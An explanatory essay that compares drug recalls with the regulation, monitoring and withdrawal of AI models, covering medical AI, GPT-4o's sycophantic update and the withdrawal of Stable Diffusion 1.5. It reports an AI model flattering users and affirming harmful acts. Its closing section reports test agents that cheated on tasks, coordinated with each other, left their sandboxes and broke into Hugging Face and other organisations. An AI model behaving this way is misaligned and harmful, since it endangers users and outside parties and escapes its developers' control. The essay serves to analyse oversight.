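A company can recall a drug batch by batch because the tablets in a batch are nearly identical. NDMA ranged from 0.1 to 240 parts per million across Huahai's batches, but a few samples from one batch indicated reasonably well how much was in the rest of it. If every tablet had a different defect, the company would have to test every tablet or recall them all.

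A recall also requires records of where the units went. FDA inspectors struggled to collect thalidomide tablets in 1962 because Merrell had not kept them. Nobody has such records for an AI model that anyone may copy.

People who rely on a recalled product need a substitute, as the valsartan shortages showed. Having several independent suppliers helps, but seven of valsartan's suppliers lost their European certificates within months, partly because they used similar chemistry.

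A recall also works only if the harm stops, or at least stops growing, once the product is gone. A patient who switched to clean tablets took in no more NDMA from the drug and could not pass it on to anyone else, though the recall could not repair damage already done to the patient's DNA. If a product has started something that spreads or continues without it, removing the product may achieve very little.

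### Change control

Drug manufacturers are supposed to catch problems like Huahai's through *change control*, a formal review of any proposed change to materials, equipment or methods. Before making the change, the company works out what it might affect, decides which tests to repeat and checks whether it needs a regulator's permission.

A company that changes how it makes a drug may repeat only its old tests. Those tests check for impurities from the old process, so valsartan made by the new one could pass them and still be dangerous. The FDA faulted Huahai for not asking whether it needed new methods to detect impurities that nobody had anticipated.

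A company can look for such impurities without having any in mind by comparing charts from before and after the change. It can then refuse to release the product until chemists have identified every new peak. The FDA asked Huahai for procedures to compare impurities with historical data in this way. The method can miss contaminants too scarce to produce a visible peak, and many of the new peaks it finds will come from harmless substances. But in Huahai's case, some laboratory work in 2012 might have prevented six years of contamination.

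European companies must now update their nitrosamine assessments when new information appears. EMA does not generally require a new assessment for every change to an approved drug, but it may request one if the change could affect the risk. So someone still has to judge beforehand which changes matter, as makers of medical software must with each update.

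## Medical AI: approving a product that changes

A company that retrains diagnostic software intends to change how its product behaves, whereas a drug manufacturer that changes its process, as Huahai did with valsartan, still intends to sell the same drug. Software that diagnoses or treats disease counts as a medical device in the United States, so the FDA has to decide how far its approval of one version covers the next.

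### Locked and updated models

A *locked* model keeps the parameters it had when the regulator authorised it. An *updated* model gets new ones after release, either when the company retrains it and sends out a new version or when software adjusts it automatically as data arrive (the FDA calls this continuous learning).

Approving a fixed product works reasonably well for a locked model, because doctors use the same version that the company tested. It works badly for a model that is updated, because a company normally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and retraining often could. A company that retrained its model every three months might need four reviews a year, and could have a newer version ready before the FDA had finished reviewing the previous one.

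Most companies avoid the problem by locking their models, according to *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026). *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* attributes this in Europe to the cost and paperwork of a new assessment. But a locked model can lose accuracy as patients, equipment and medical practice change, so a rule that keeps untested updates from patients can also leave outdated models in use.

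### The predetermined change control plan

Congress created another route in December 2022. A company can now file a *predetermined change control plan* with its application that sets out the changes it expects to make. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without applying again. The plan has three parts, described below from the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in 2025 under the same title.

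**The description of modifications** lists each planned change and the reason for it. It states how often the company expects to update the model, whether a person or software will make the change, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA recommends that companies keep the list short and include only specific changes they can test.

**The modification protocol** describes how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The company must set the pass marks in advance and keep the test data away from the developers. The protocol also defines what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or a measured fall in accuracy.

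**The impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol will control the risks.

A plan can cover retraining on the same kind of data to improve accuracy, using new sources of that data (such as another make of scanner), adding a few inputs, and making some changes for particular groups of patients. It can't change the device's intended use, and it can rarely add a new medical purpose. The FDA illustrates these limits with hypothetical devices.

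| Device | Allowed under its plan | Needs a new application |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intensive care monitor that warns when a patient becomes unstable | Retraining that reduces false alarms without missing many more cases | A claim that the retrained model can also predict instability in advance |
| Software that helps doctors assess skin lesions | Use on more smartphones with good enough cameras | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or by patients themselves |
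| X-ray software that flags misplaced feeding tubes | Retraining that finds more misplaced tubes | Detection of a collapsed lung |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, if the company judges the results against a different standard from the one in its protocol |

In the first example, the company retrains the monitor as planned and discovers that it has gained an unexpected ability. The ability is welcome, but it still needs a new review because the protocol contains no test for predictions about the future. The ventilator example shows that a company can also lose the plan's protection by making a planned change in a way the plan does not describe. Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal.

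### Fibresolve's second version

IMVARIA's Fibresolve analyses chest CT scans to help doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. More than 200 other lung diseases can resemble it, and patients with unclear scans may need a surgical biopsy. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024 together with a change plan.

Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 combines version 1 with a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. If those measurements are missing, the software goes back to version 1.

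In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the disease whom the software identifies, and *specificity* is the share of patients without it whom the software clears.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
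| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity, all 300 patients | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Specificity, all 300 patients | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| Sensitivity, 137 patients with detailed scans | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| Specificity, 137 patients with detailed scans | 82.5% | 84.5% |

Fibresolve is intended for detailed scans. On these, version 2 correctly classified one more of the 40 patients with the disease and two more of the 97 without it than version 1 did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The protocol required only that version 2 meet the original minimum standards and be shown not to be 10 or more percentage points worse than version 1. Across all 300 patients, its sensitivity was 3.6 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 points lower to 9.1 points higher, so it passed.

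A margin like this can let accuracy decline over several updates. A version that is really four points worse can pass if the test includes enough patients, and three such updates would lose 12 points. Comparing each new version with both its predecessor and the original prevents this. Afdideh and colleagues built such a check into AEGIS, their software for supervising updates. In one experiment, a retrained model's sensitivity fell from the original 72.3% to 70.2%, still above the fixed minimum, and AEGIS referred the model to human reviewers.

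The Fibresolve comparison is also limited because its 300 patients came from registries and trials that collected cases between 2005 and 2018. The results show that version 2 does about as well as version 1 on those patients, but not how well either version does on today's patients and scanners.

### Changes that nobody planned

The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) advises companies to identify foreseeable updates and write them into their applications, but such a plan can't include a fix for a problem nobody has thought of. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* makes the same point about similar plans proposed for Europe, and adds that makers of innovative devices often can't anticipate the changes they will need.

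Suppose doctors find that a program for detecting skin cancer misses cancers on tattooed skin, and that fixing it requires a new kind of image. If the plan does not mention such images, the company has to submit the fix for review. In the meantime, doctors either keep using the faulty version or do without the program.

The FDA's list of questions for companies partly covers surprises. It includes how a company will respond to previously unknown risks and whether it has a plan to restore an earlier version. Restoring an earlier version works well if an update caused the harm, but it does not help if the model has stayed the same and the patients have changed, because the earlier version may do even worse on them.

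### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want to know which patients are developing it. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, offered its customers a model that calculated a sepsis risk score from each patient's record. Epic had developed the model using data from about 405,000 patient visits at three health systems from 2013 to 2015.

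Epic's own documents reported an *area under the curve* of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an area under the curve of 0.63.

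At the alert threshold the researchers used, the model raised an alarm in 6,971 stays. About one in eight of these patients (843) had sepsis, and the model missed another 1,709 who did. It identified 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not promptly given antibiotics, or one for every 38 stays with an alarm.

Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. Tuning the threshold would have changed the balance between false alarms and missed cases, but not the area under the curve, which covers every possible threshold. Part of the gap may come from differences in how Epic and the researchers defined sepsis, but that doesn't help a hospital that relied on Epic's figure to decide whether the alarms were worth having.

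Another weakness was that the model's inputs included doctors' orders for antibiotics, so a high score could partly mean that a doctor already suspected an infection. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran and colleagues (2024) measured an area under the curve of 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When they counted only predictions made before treatment began, the model did no better than chance.

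STAT News reported in 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model. Epic now recommended training it on each hospital's own data before use. It had also adopted a more common definition of when sepsis begins and made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders. Local training should make the model fit a hospital's patients better, but it also gives each hospital a different version, so a good result in Michigan is weaker evidence that the version in Texas works.

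The FDA had not reviewed the model, so the case does not show that FDA approval fails. Tools that health-record vendors supply to their customers fall into a gap in oversight, according to *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025), a paper for the Paragon Health Institute, an American health policy think tank. The poor performance was also foreseeable, because anyone with access to another hospital's records could have run the same test before hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

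### How the same code becomes less accurate

Performance can change because the model receives different data. A new scanner may produce sharper images, or a hospital may start admitting older patients. Statisticians call this *covariate shift*. Performance can also change because the same data come to mean something different, which they call *concept drift*. For example, if doctors start testing everyone for an infection instead of only the sickest patients, an order for the test no longer indicates that a patient is in danger.

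A model can become less useful where a disease is rarer, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. For example, a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% will raise 800 correct alarms and 900 false ones per 10,000 patients in a hospital where 10% of patients have the disease. In a hospital where only 2% have the disease, it will raise 160 correct alarms and 980 false ones. About six in seven alarms at the second hospital will be false, so doctors there may learn to ignore them.

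Sensitivity often changes too. The second version of Fibresolve identified 44.6% of all patients with the disease, but only 11.8% of those whose lung capacity was still good. A clinic that sees mainly early cases would therefore get much worse results from the software than a specialist hospital would.

The Covid-19 pandemic changed the mix of patients in hospitals within weeks. Wong and colleagues studied 24 American hospitals that used Epic's sepsis model and found that the share of patients with an alarm each day rose from 9% to 21% as the pandemic began. Some of the extra alarms were probably justified, since many Covid patients were very ill, but nurses and doctors had to respond to far more alarms even though the model had not changed. The University of Michigan switched the alarms off in April 2020.

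Software can detect some of these shifts without checking whether any prediction was right. Afdideh and colleagues tested whether their software could tell two hospitals' patients apart by comparing 34 measurements. It often could with groups of 25 patients and always could with groups of 500, with no false alarms when both groups came from the same hospital. This shows that the two hospitals' data differed, but not that a model would be less accurate at either one. The software also does not test for concept drift.

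To measure accuracy directly, a hospital has to find out which patients had the disease. This becomes harder if the model works. If a sepsis alarm leads doctors to treat a patient early, they may prevent the sepsis, and the alarm will look false. Fibresolve is meant for use before invasive tests. Surgical tissue was available for nearly 95% of patients in its validation, but if the software spares later patients a biopsy, the hospital will have less evidence to check it against.

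### What recalls and injury reports reveal

The FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices by June 2026, according to Afdideh and colleagues. Many were authorised through a route that requires them to be similar enough to an existing device but does not usually require a trial in patients. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) examined the public summaries of 691 devices. Nearly half did not describe the study design, and only six reported a randomised trial. Companies may have run studies that the summaries leave out, but doctors who haven't seen those studies can't judge them.

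*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) found that 60 of 950 devices had been involved in 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most of the recalled devices had not been through a clinical trial. This fits the idea that too little testing lets faults through but does not prove it, because popular devices also get more scrutiny, which makes their faults more likely to be found. For software, a recall may mean only that the company sends out a correction, which can reach hospitals faster than replacement valsartan reached pharmacies.

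Injury reports are even less informative. According to Afdideh and colleagues' summary, Babic and colleagues found 943 reports in the FDA's device database for 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023, an average of just over one per device, and judged the system inadequate for assessing safety. A slow loss of accuracy never appears in the database because it is not an event that anyone has to report.

Doctors can easily overlook such a decline, as they overlooked the heart attacks caused by rofecoxib, because they already expect the program to be wrong sometimes. If its sensitivity fell from 80% to 70%, a doctor with ten patients who had the disease would see the program miss, on average, three of them instead of two.

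### Monitoring every device or only some

The FDA has limited powers to require studies of a device once it is on sale. It can order one in certain cases, for example if a failure would probably have serious consequences or if many children use the device. In draft guidance from January 2025, it encouraged companies to submit plans for monitoring performance but did not generally require them. Coleman and Pencina report that the agency also lacks the staff to monitor every device.

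The Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, suggested a network of *assurance laboratories* that would test algorithms on data from many health systems and publish the results for hospitals thinking of buying them. Under a rival proposal, based on the American system for regulating medical laboratories, each hospital would have its own accredited unit to test every model on local patients and keep checking it.

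Coleman and Pencina think both plans would cost too much. Assurance laboratories would need experts and representative data for every medical use, and large technology companies might gain influence over tests of their competitors' products. Local units would know their own patients, but small hospitals could not afford the staff, and hundreds of hospitals might do the same work without sharing the results. If these costs made hospitals give up useful AI, patients would lose its benefits, as they did when approval delayed good drugs.

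Coleman and Pencina would concentrate on devices that could seriously harm patients and whose output is *unpredictable*, meaning the same input may produce different outputs. For a model that keeps learning, the maker would rerun the original tests at gradually longer intervals. For a model with built-in randomness, hospitals would record errors and other problems from actual use and submit summaries, but not patients' records, to a shared registry. Participation would be voluntary, but Coleman and Pencina expect companies and hospitals to join for fear of lawsuits.

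The definition of unpredictability leaves out an important kind of failure. A locked model with no randomness always gives the same answer to the same scan, so rerunning its original tests will produce the original score even if it now misses half the cases at another hospital. Epic's first sepsis model was this kind of model. Coleman and Pencina partly allow for this, because they also count unrepresentative training data as a reason for monitoring and accept that hospitals may add their own test data. Whether their scheme would have caught Epic's model depends on whether anyone had recognised in advance that its training data were unsuitable.

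Targeting therefore works best against dangers that people can predict from a device's design. Broader monitoring protects better against surprises, but only if hospitals can afford to do it properly. Some checks are cheaper because they require no expert diagnosis, such as counting a model's alarms or comparing its inputs with last year's. A daily count would have shown the jump in sepsis alarms in 2020. Hospitals could run these cheaper checks on all their models and reserve the expensive work of confirming diagnoses for devices that are dangerous or whose counts have changed.

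### Generative models

Generative AI makes both approval and monitoring harder. A language model often chooses its words partly at random, so a doctor who asks the same question twice may get two different answers. Doctors can also ask it almost anything, whereas Fibresolve analyses one kind of scan to answer one question. The FDA says in slides on the subject that a generative AI device may need review as a new device type, with special requirements such as a plan for monitoring its performance.

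A predetermined change control plan is also difficult to write for these devices. The FDA wants a short list of changes, each with its own test, but retraining a language model to summarise patient records better may alter its advice on drug doses. The company would have to test abilities it had not meant to change. If the company builds its device on another company's general-purpose model, it may not control the updates. The other company could replace or withdraw the model for reasons unrelated to medicine. The regulator must also decide whether it is authorising the device or the underlying model.

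## GPT-4o and Stable Diffusion 1.5: withdrawing a released model

In April 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT's users a new version of its model GPT-4o that flattered them and agreed with them too readily. Five days after the release began, OpenAI had returned them to an earlier version. Runway, another AI company, had much less ability to withdraw Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator whose training data included illegal pictures of child abuse. Runway deleted the main public copy in August 2024, but it had published the weights almost two years earlier, and other people's copies kept working.

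### An update that passed its tests

After a language model's initial training, developers usually train it further on scored answers. The model writes answers to a request, a program scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI combines several scores, such as those for correctness and safety. In the April update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Users often prefer an answer that agrees with them, so their votes can reward agreement. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new score and other changes together probably weakened the main score, which had been holding back *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

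OpenAI found that the new version flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a Bloomberg report that when a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations in praise of hunger, ChatGPT supplied them.

OpenAI had checked the update in four ways before releasing it.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
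| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard sets of questions | Maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly misuse by malicious users, and answers about subjects such as suicide and health | Did not stop the launch |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
| Trial with a small number of users | Votes, preferences between two answers, and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

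None of these checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's published rules for its models discourage it. The fault was foreseeable. Researchers had been measuring sycophancy in language models since 2022. In a simple test, a tester asks each of a set of factual questions twice, once neutrally and once after stating a wrong opinion, and counts how often the opinion changes the answer.

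The expert testers came closest to finding the fault. Some worried about the model's tone, but they had no figures to set against the good results, and OpenAI went ahead. It later called this the wrong decision. Huahai's chemists made a similar mistake when they treated an unexplained peak on their charts as noise.

### Why the small trial gave the wrong answer

The trial with a small number of users was a form of staged exposure, and it failed because it measured whether people liked the model. Suppose users approve of 70% of the old version's answers and 72% of the new version's, and the whole gain comes from flattery. With 100,000 votes on each version, the gap is far too large to be due to chance. Collecting a million votes would make the company even more confident in the release, although it should have stopped it.

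A longer trial might have helped more than a larger one. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account, published on 29 April, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone may enjoy praise on Monday and by Friday regret a decision it encouraged. A vote on Monday's answer does not record that regret, so even in a longer trial the company would have had to ask about the decision.

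OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, and to let doubts about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good. It may also offer some versions first to volunteers who want to give feedback. Like Merck's RotaTeq trial, the new test checks for a known fault. Letting testers' doubts block a launch could also catch an unknown one, because a tester can report that something is wrong without knowing what it is. But every change of style will feel odd to someone, so keeping this promise will mean delaying some harmless updates.

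### Five days, 500 million users

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Staff watched early use and read users' complaints, and by Sunday they were sure something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults.

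OpenAI's withdrawal was far faster than that of RotaShield or rofecoxib. OpenAI controlled the servers, so it did not have to trace tablets or notify pharmacies. The fault was also easy to see, because regular users knew how ChatGPT had answered the week before and could notice the change from a single absurd compliment. If the model had become slightly more agreeable every month, there might have been no outcry.

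The drawback is that a hosted model can also reach everyone within a day or two, so a rollback shortens exposure without reducing the number of people exposed. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If they had all used the faulty version every day for four days, their total exposure would have equalled that of 5.5 million people using it daily for a year. The true figure is lower because many people don't use ChatGPT every day.

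A slower release would not necessarily have protected them. Suppose a fault seriously harms one user in a million each day, and restoring the old version takes one day after the company notices the fault. In the table's first and third rows, the company notices only when 1,500 people have been harmed. In the second row, its staff contact users to look for harm and find the fault in three days.

| Release | How the company notices | Days until the fault is gone | People harmed |
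| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 500 million users at once | 1,500 cases | 4 | 2,000 |
| 5 million users first | Active checks | 4 | 20 |
| 5 million users first | 1,500 cases | 301 | 1,505 |

Waiting for complaints from a small group saves only a quarter of the victims, while active checks save 99%. Waiting also takes ten months, during which most users go without any benefits of the update. Staged exposure therefore depends on someone looking for harm at each stage, as Merck's staff did when they phoned the families of vaccinated infants.

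Releasing a model to every user also leaves no comparison group. If half of ChatGPT's users had kept the old version for a month, researchers could have compared how the two groups fared. After 25 April, they could mainly compare users with the same users a week earlier, which is adequate for detecting a change of tone but poor for detecting a rare injury.

### The deletion of Stable Diffusion 1.5

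Stable Diffusion turns a written description into a picture. Runway published the weights of version 1.5 in October 2022 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Anyone with a good home computer could run the model. Its developers had trained it on images from LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to captioned pictures on the web, compiled by the German non-profit LAION.

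David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, examined the list for his December 2023 paper *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. He compared the linked pictures with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, which let him check them without viewing them. He found more than 3,200 suspected images, and specialists at child protection organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them. The true number was probably higher, because many links no longer worked and fingerprints identify only pictures that the authorities already have.

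LAION took the list offline within days, and in August 2024 it published a cleaned version with more than 2,000 links removed. Cleaning the list protects models trained on it later, but it can't change models already trained on the old version. Thiel had therefore also recommended that websites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked added safeguards, where feasible.

The main copy stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months. Runway deleted it in late August 2024, telling the Associated Press that it was retiring research models it no longer maintained. A mirror soon appeared on the same website under almost the same name. Programs that fetched the model from Runway's page stopped working, but their owners only had to change the address.

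Nobody knows how many copies remain on private computers. Many users have altered the model, and each altered version keeps much of what the original learned. Some of these versions serve harmless purposes, such as drawing in a particular style. Stability AI, which had helped to develop the first version, filtered explicit pictures more strictly when it trained version 2. Many users stayed with 1.5, partly because they disliked the filter.

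| | GPT-4o update | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who could run it | OpenAI, on servers it controlled | Anyone with a copy |
| Who found the fault | Users and staff, within three days | An outside researcher, after 14 months |
| When the developer acted | Three days after the release began | 22 months after release |
| What remained in use | An earlier version of GPT-4o | Mirrors, private copies and altered versions |

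### One copy is enough

A drug recall can succeed even if it misses some tablets, because each tablet can harm only the patient who swallows it. A company that recovers 99% of them prevents about 99% of the remaining harm. But recovering 99% of the copies of a model may achieve almost nothing, because anyone who still has one can put it back on the internet. If 1,000 people hold copies and each has a 99% chance of deleting theirs when asked, the chance that all of them do is about one in 23,000.

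In November 2025, Google removed Gemma, one of its open-weights language models, from a website where people could try it, after an American senator complained that it had invented an accusation of misconduct against her. Google could not withdraw the copies people had already downloaded, so they could go on using the model.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) identifies almost 35,000 altered image models that people could download to produce pictures of a particular real person, nearly always a woman. These models had been downloaded almost 15 million times since late 2022. Many were based on some version of Stable Diffusion, and making one could take as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes. Civitai, the website that hosted most of them, banned models of real people in May 2025, but the ban did not delete the copies people had already downloaded.

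Removing the main copy can still do some good. Many people use whatever is easiest to find, and some would give up if they had to search for an old model on an obscure site. Deleting the model soon after release might also limit how many people download the weights. Neither effect does much to stop someone determined to produce illegal pictures, because they need to find the model only once.

### Can outsiders repair an open model?

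Supporters of open release reply that it lets thousands of people look for faults and fix them without waiting for the developer. The Stanford study supports the claim about finding faults. Thiel could examine the training data only because LAION had published the list, whereas nobody outside OpenAI can check what is in GPT-4o's training data. But a developer can allow this kind of check by publishing its data without publishing its weights.

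Open weights have other advantages for safety. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model decides when to update it, so the model can't change unexpectedly. Researchers can also repeat a test years later on the same version. When a company retires a hosted model, outsiders may no longer be able to check what it did, whereas a regulator can keep tablets from a recalled batch and analyse them again.

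The second half of the reply, about repair, depends on who the fault harms, because a repair to published weights reaches only the users who choose to install it. Hospitals running an open model that misreads X-rays have good reason to install a better version. But if a model can produce pictures of abuse, the victims are people other than its users, and users who want such pictures will keep the version that makes them. The original Stable Diffusion software came with a filter for explicit images, which users could switch off by changing a few lines of code.

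Sycophancy falls between these cases because the user is the person most likely to be harmed but may also enjoy the flattery. If OpenAI had published the weights of its April update, most people would probably have moved to a better version, but some of those most attached to its praise would have kept it. OpenAI could overrule their preference because it ran the servers. This control protects users when the company judges well, but it also lets a company withdraw a version that many users had good reasons to prefer.

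### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI's rollback in April restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, which many people also found too agreeable. In August 2025 the company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5. Some users had become attached to the model, and the protests were so strong that OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

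OpenAI's second attempt to withdraw GPT-4o was more careful. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. By then, only 0.1% of users were choosing it on a given day. The company said that users had asked for more time to move their work and liked GPT-4o's warmth, so it had made later models friendlier and given users more control over the models' tone. It also said that outside developers could still build on GPT-4o for the time being, and that business and university customers would keep it in some customised tools until 3 April.

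Patients taking recalled valsartan needed a substitute, but any uncontaminated tablet with the same ingredient would do. A substitute for GPT-4o is harder to define. A novelist who liked its prose may be satisfied with a newer model that writes in a similar style. For someone who relied on it for approval, a substitute that gave the same approval would have the same fault, and one that didn't might feel like a loss. The protests show that people valued the model, but not whether it was good for them, since a sycophantic model would be popular either way.

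The 0.1% share may also be misleading. In a service with hundreds of millions of users, it could represent several hundred thousand people, and those who deliberately select an old model probably depend on it more than the average user does. Two weeks' notice is short for them. But delaying the withdrawal is also dangerous if the model is harming the people who are most reluctant to give it up.

### The lawsuits

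In 2025, families began suing OpenAI over deaths and mental breakdowns. That November, lawyers filed seven cases in California, four of them about suicides. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs allege that the company released GPT-4o in 2024 despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026) describes a further allegation that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into one week to launch a day before Google.

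In February 2026 a court in San Francisco agreed to handle twelve of the cases together, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By June there were at least 18. A federal judge also allowed a separate case about a murder and suicide to go ahead. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026) describes the ruling as a decision about overlapping courts, not about who was at fault.

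State governments have also sued OpenAI, starting with Florida in June 2026 and eight more states in October. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), those eight mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety, and cite sycophancy as evidence that it tried to make users dependent. Oregon sued on 17 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit* (2026). The families' cases were still before the San Francisco court on 1 December, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026).

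The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how many people GPT-4o harmed. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, so one would expect about 45,000 suicides a year among 500 million people even if chatbots had no effect. Rofecoxib raised the same difficulty, but courts now have a kind of evidence they lacked then. A saved conversation records exactly what the model told a particular person, although it does not prove what that person would have done otherwise.

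Several of the deaths came after the rollback. Sam Nelson died in May 2025 after taking a combination of drugs that his parents allege ChatGPT had advised. OpenAI replied that he had used an earlier version that was no longer available, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court* (2026). If the families are right, the April update was an extreme case of a fault GPT-4o already had, so going back to an earlier version could not remove it.

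### What a rollback leaves behind

Withdrawing a model stops it from giving new answers but does not affect answers people are already following. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports an allegation by Bowen Wan's parents that GPT-4o drew up a 25-day schedule for stopping her epilepsy medicine. She died on 12 February 2026, the day before the model left ChatGPT. Her parents have not proved their claim, and OpenAI had not yet answered it in court. If it is true, withdrawing GPT-4o a week earlier would have ended its encouragement but left her with the schedule.

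A drug company can write to doctors and ask them to examine patients who took a recalled drug. A company that hosts a model could do something similar, because it often has records of the conversations. It could search the four days of the faulty update for advice on subjects such as medicines or debts, and send a correction to the users who received it. OpenAI mentions no such step in either of its accounts. The search would require people or software to read very private conversations, and a mistaken warning could frighten people who had received good advice. It might still be worth doing for serious subjects.

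A withdrawn model can also influence its successors. OpenAI says that users' comments about GPT-4o shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. This may only have made the newer models more pleasant, but some of the commenters had grown used to praise. Users' votes on the faulty version's answers could have a similar effect if a developer used them in later training. People also post chatbot answers on the web, where developers collect text to train new models.

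A faulty model may pass on its faults to models trained on its output, even if the developer filters out its worst answers. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave one model a liking for owls and had it write only lists of numbers. A second model, built from the same starting point and trained on those lists, also came to favour owls. The effect disappeared when the two models had different starting points, so the risk is mainly for a developer that trains new versions of a model on the output of old ones. Such a developer would need to record which version produced each piece of its training data, as tablet makers record the source of their ingredients. Without those records, it could restore an old version within a day and still not know which of its newer models had been trained on the faulty one's output.

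## The 2026 agent incidents: harm during testing

The public encountered the faults of GPT-4o and Stable Diffusion 1.5 after release, but in 2026, AI models broke into other people's computer systems while OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic were still training or testing them. The models were running as *agents*, meaning they could work through a task in many steps, running programs and using other software. Developers usually test agents in a *sandbox*, an isolated computer meant to keep them from affecting anything outside it.

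### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, with some of their usual safeguards turned off to see their full ability. The most active was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, but the agents rarely gave up. Many that should have been working alone began exchanging messages. Some then got onto the internet and broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face.

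*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines why the agents attacked Hugging Face. The investigators, from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI. Many agents had already worked out their answers by cheating, but their notes show that they expected an automatic scorer to reject answers obtained that way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about the scorer. But the scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack could not have improved their scores. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report, and they did not examine how the company had handled the incident.

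According to OpenAI's technical report, from 11 to 13 July the agents ran programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and other credentials, and copied four private collections of code. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found the agents had opened no customer content except five datasets apparently related to the tests.

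Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network three days later. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials, heard that Hugging Face had already done so, and only then learned that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI (2026) told the public this on 21 July.

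### Three organisations that Anthropic's models entered

The news led Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that models in six of those runs had entered the systems of three outside organisations, with the earliest cases in April. The instructions for each test described a simulation with no internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the tests had left the connection open, and the models treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

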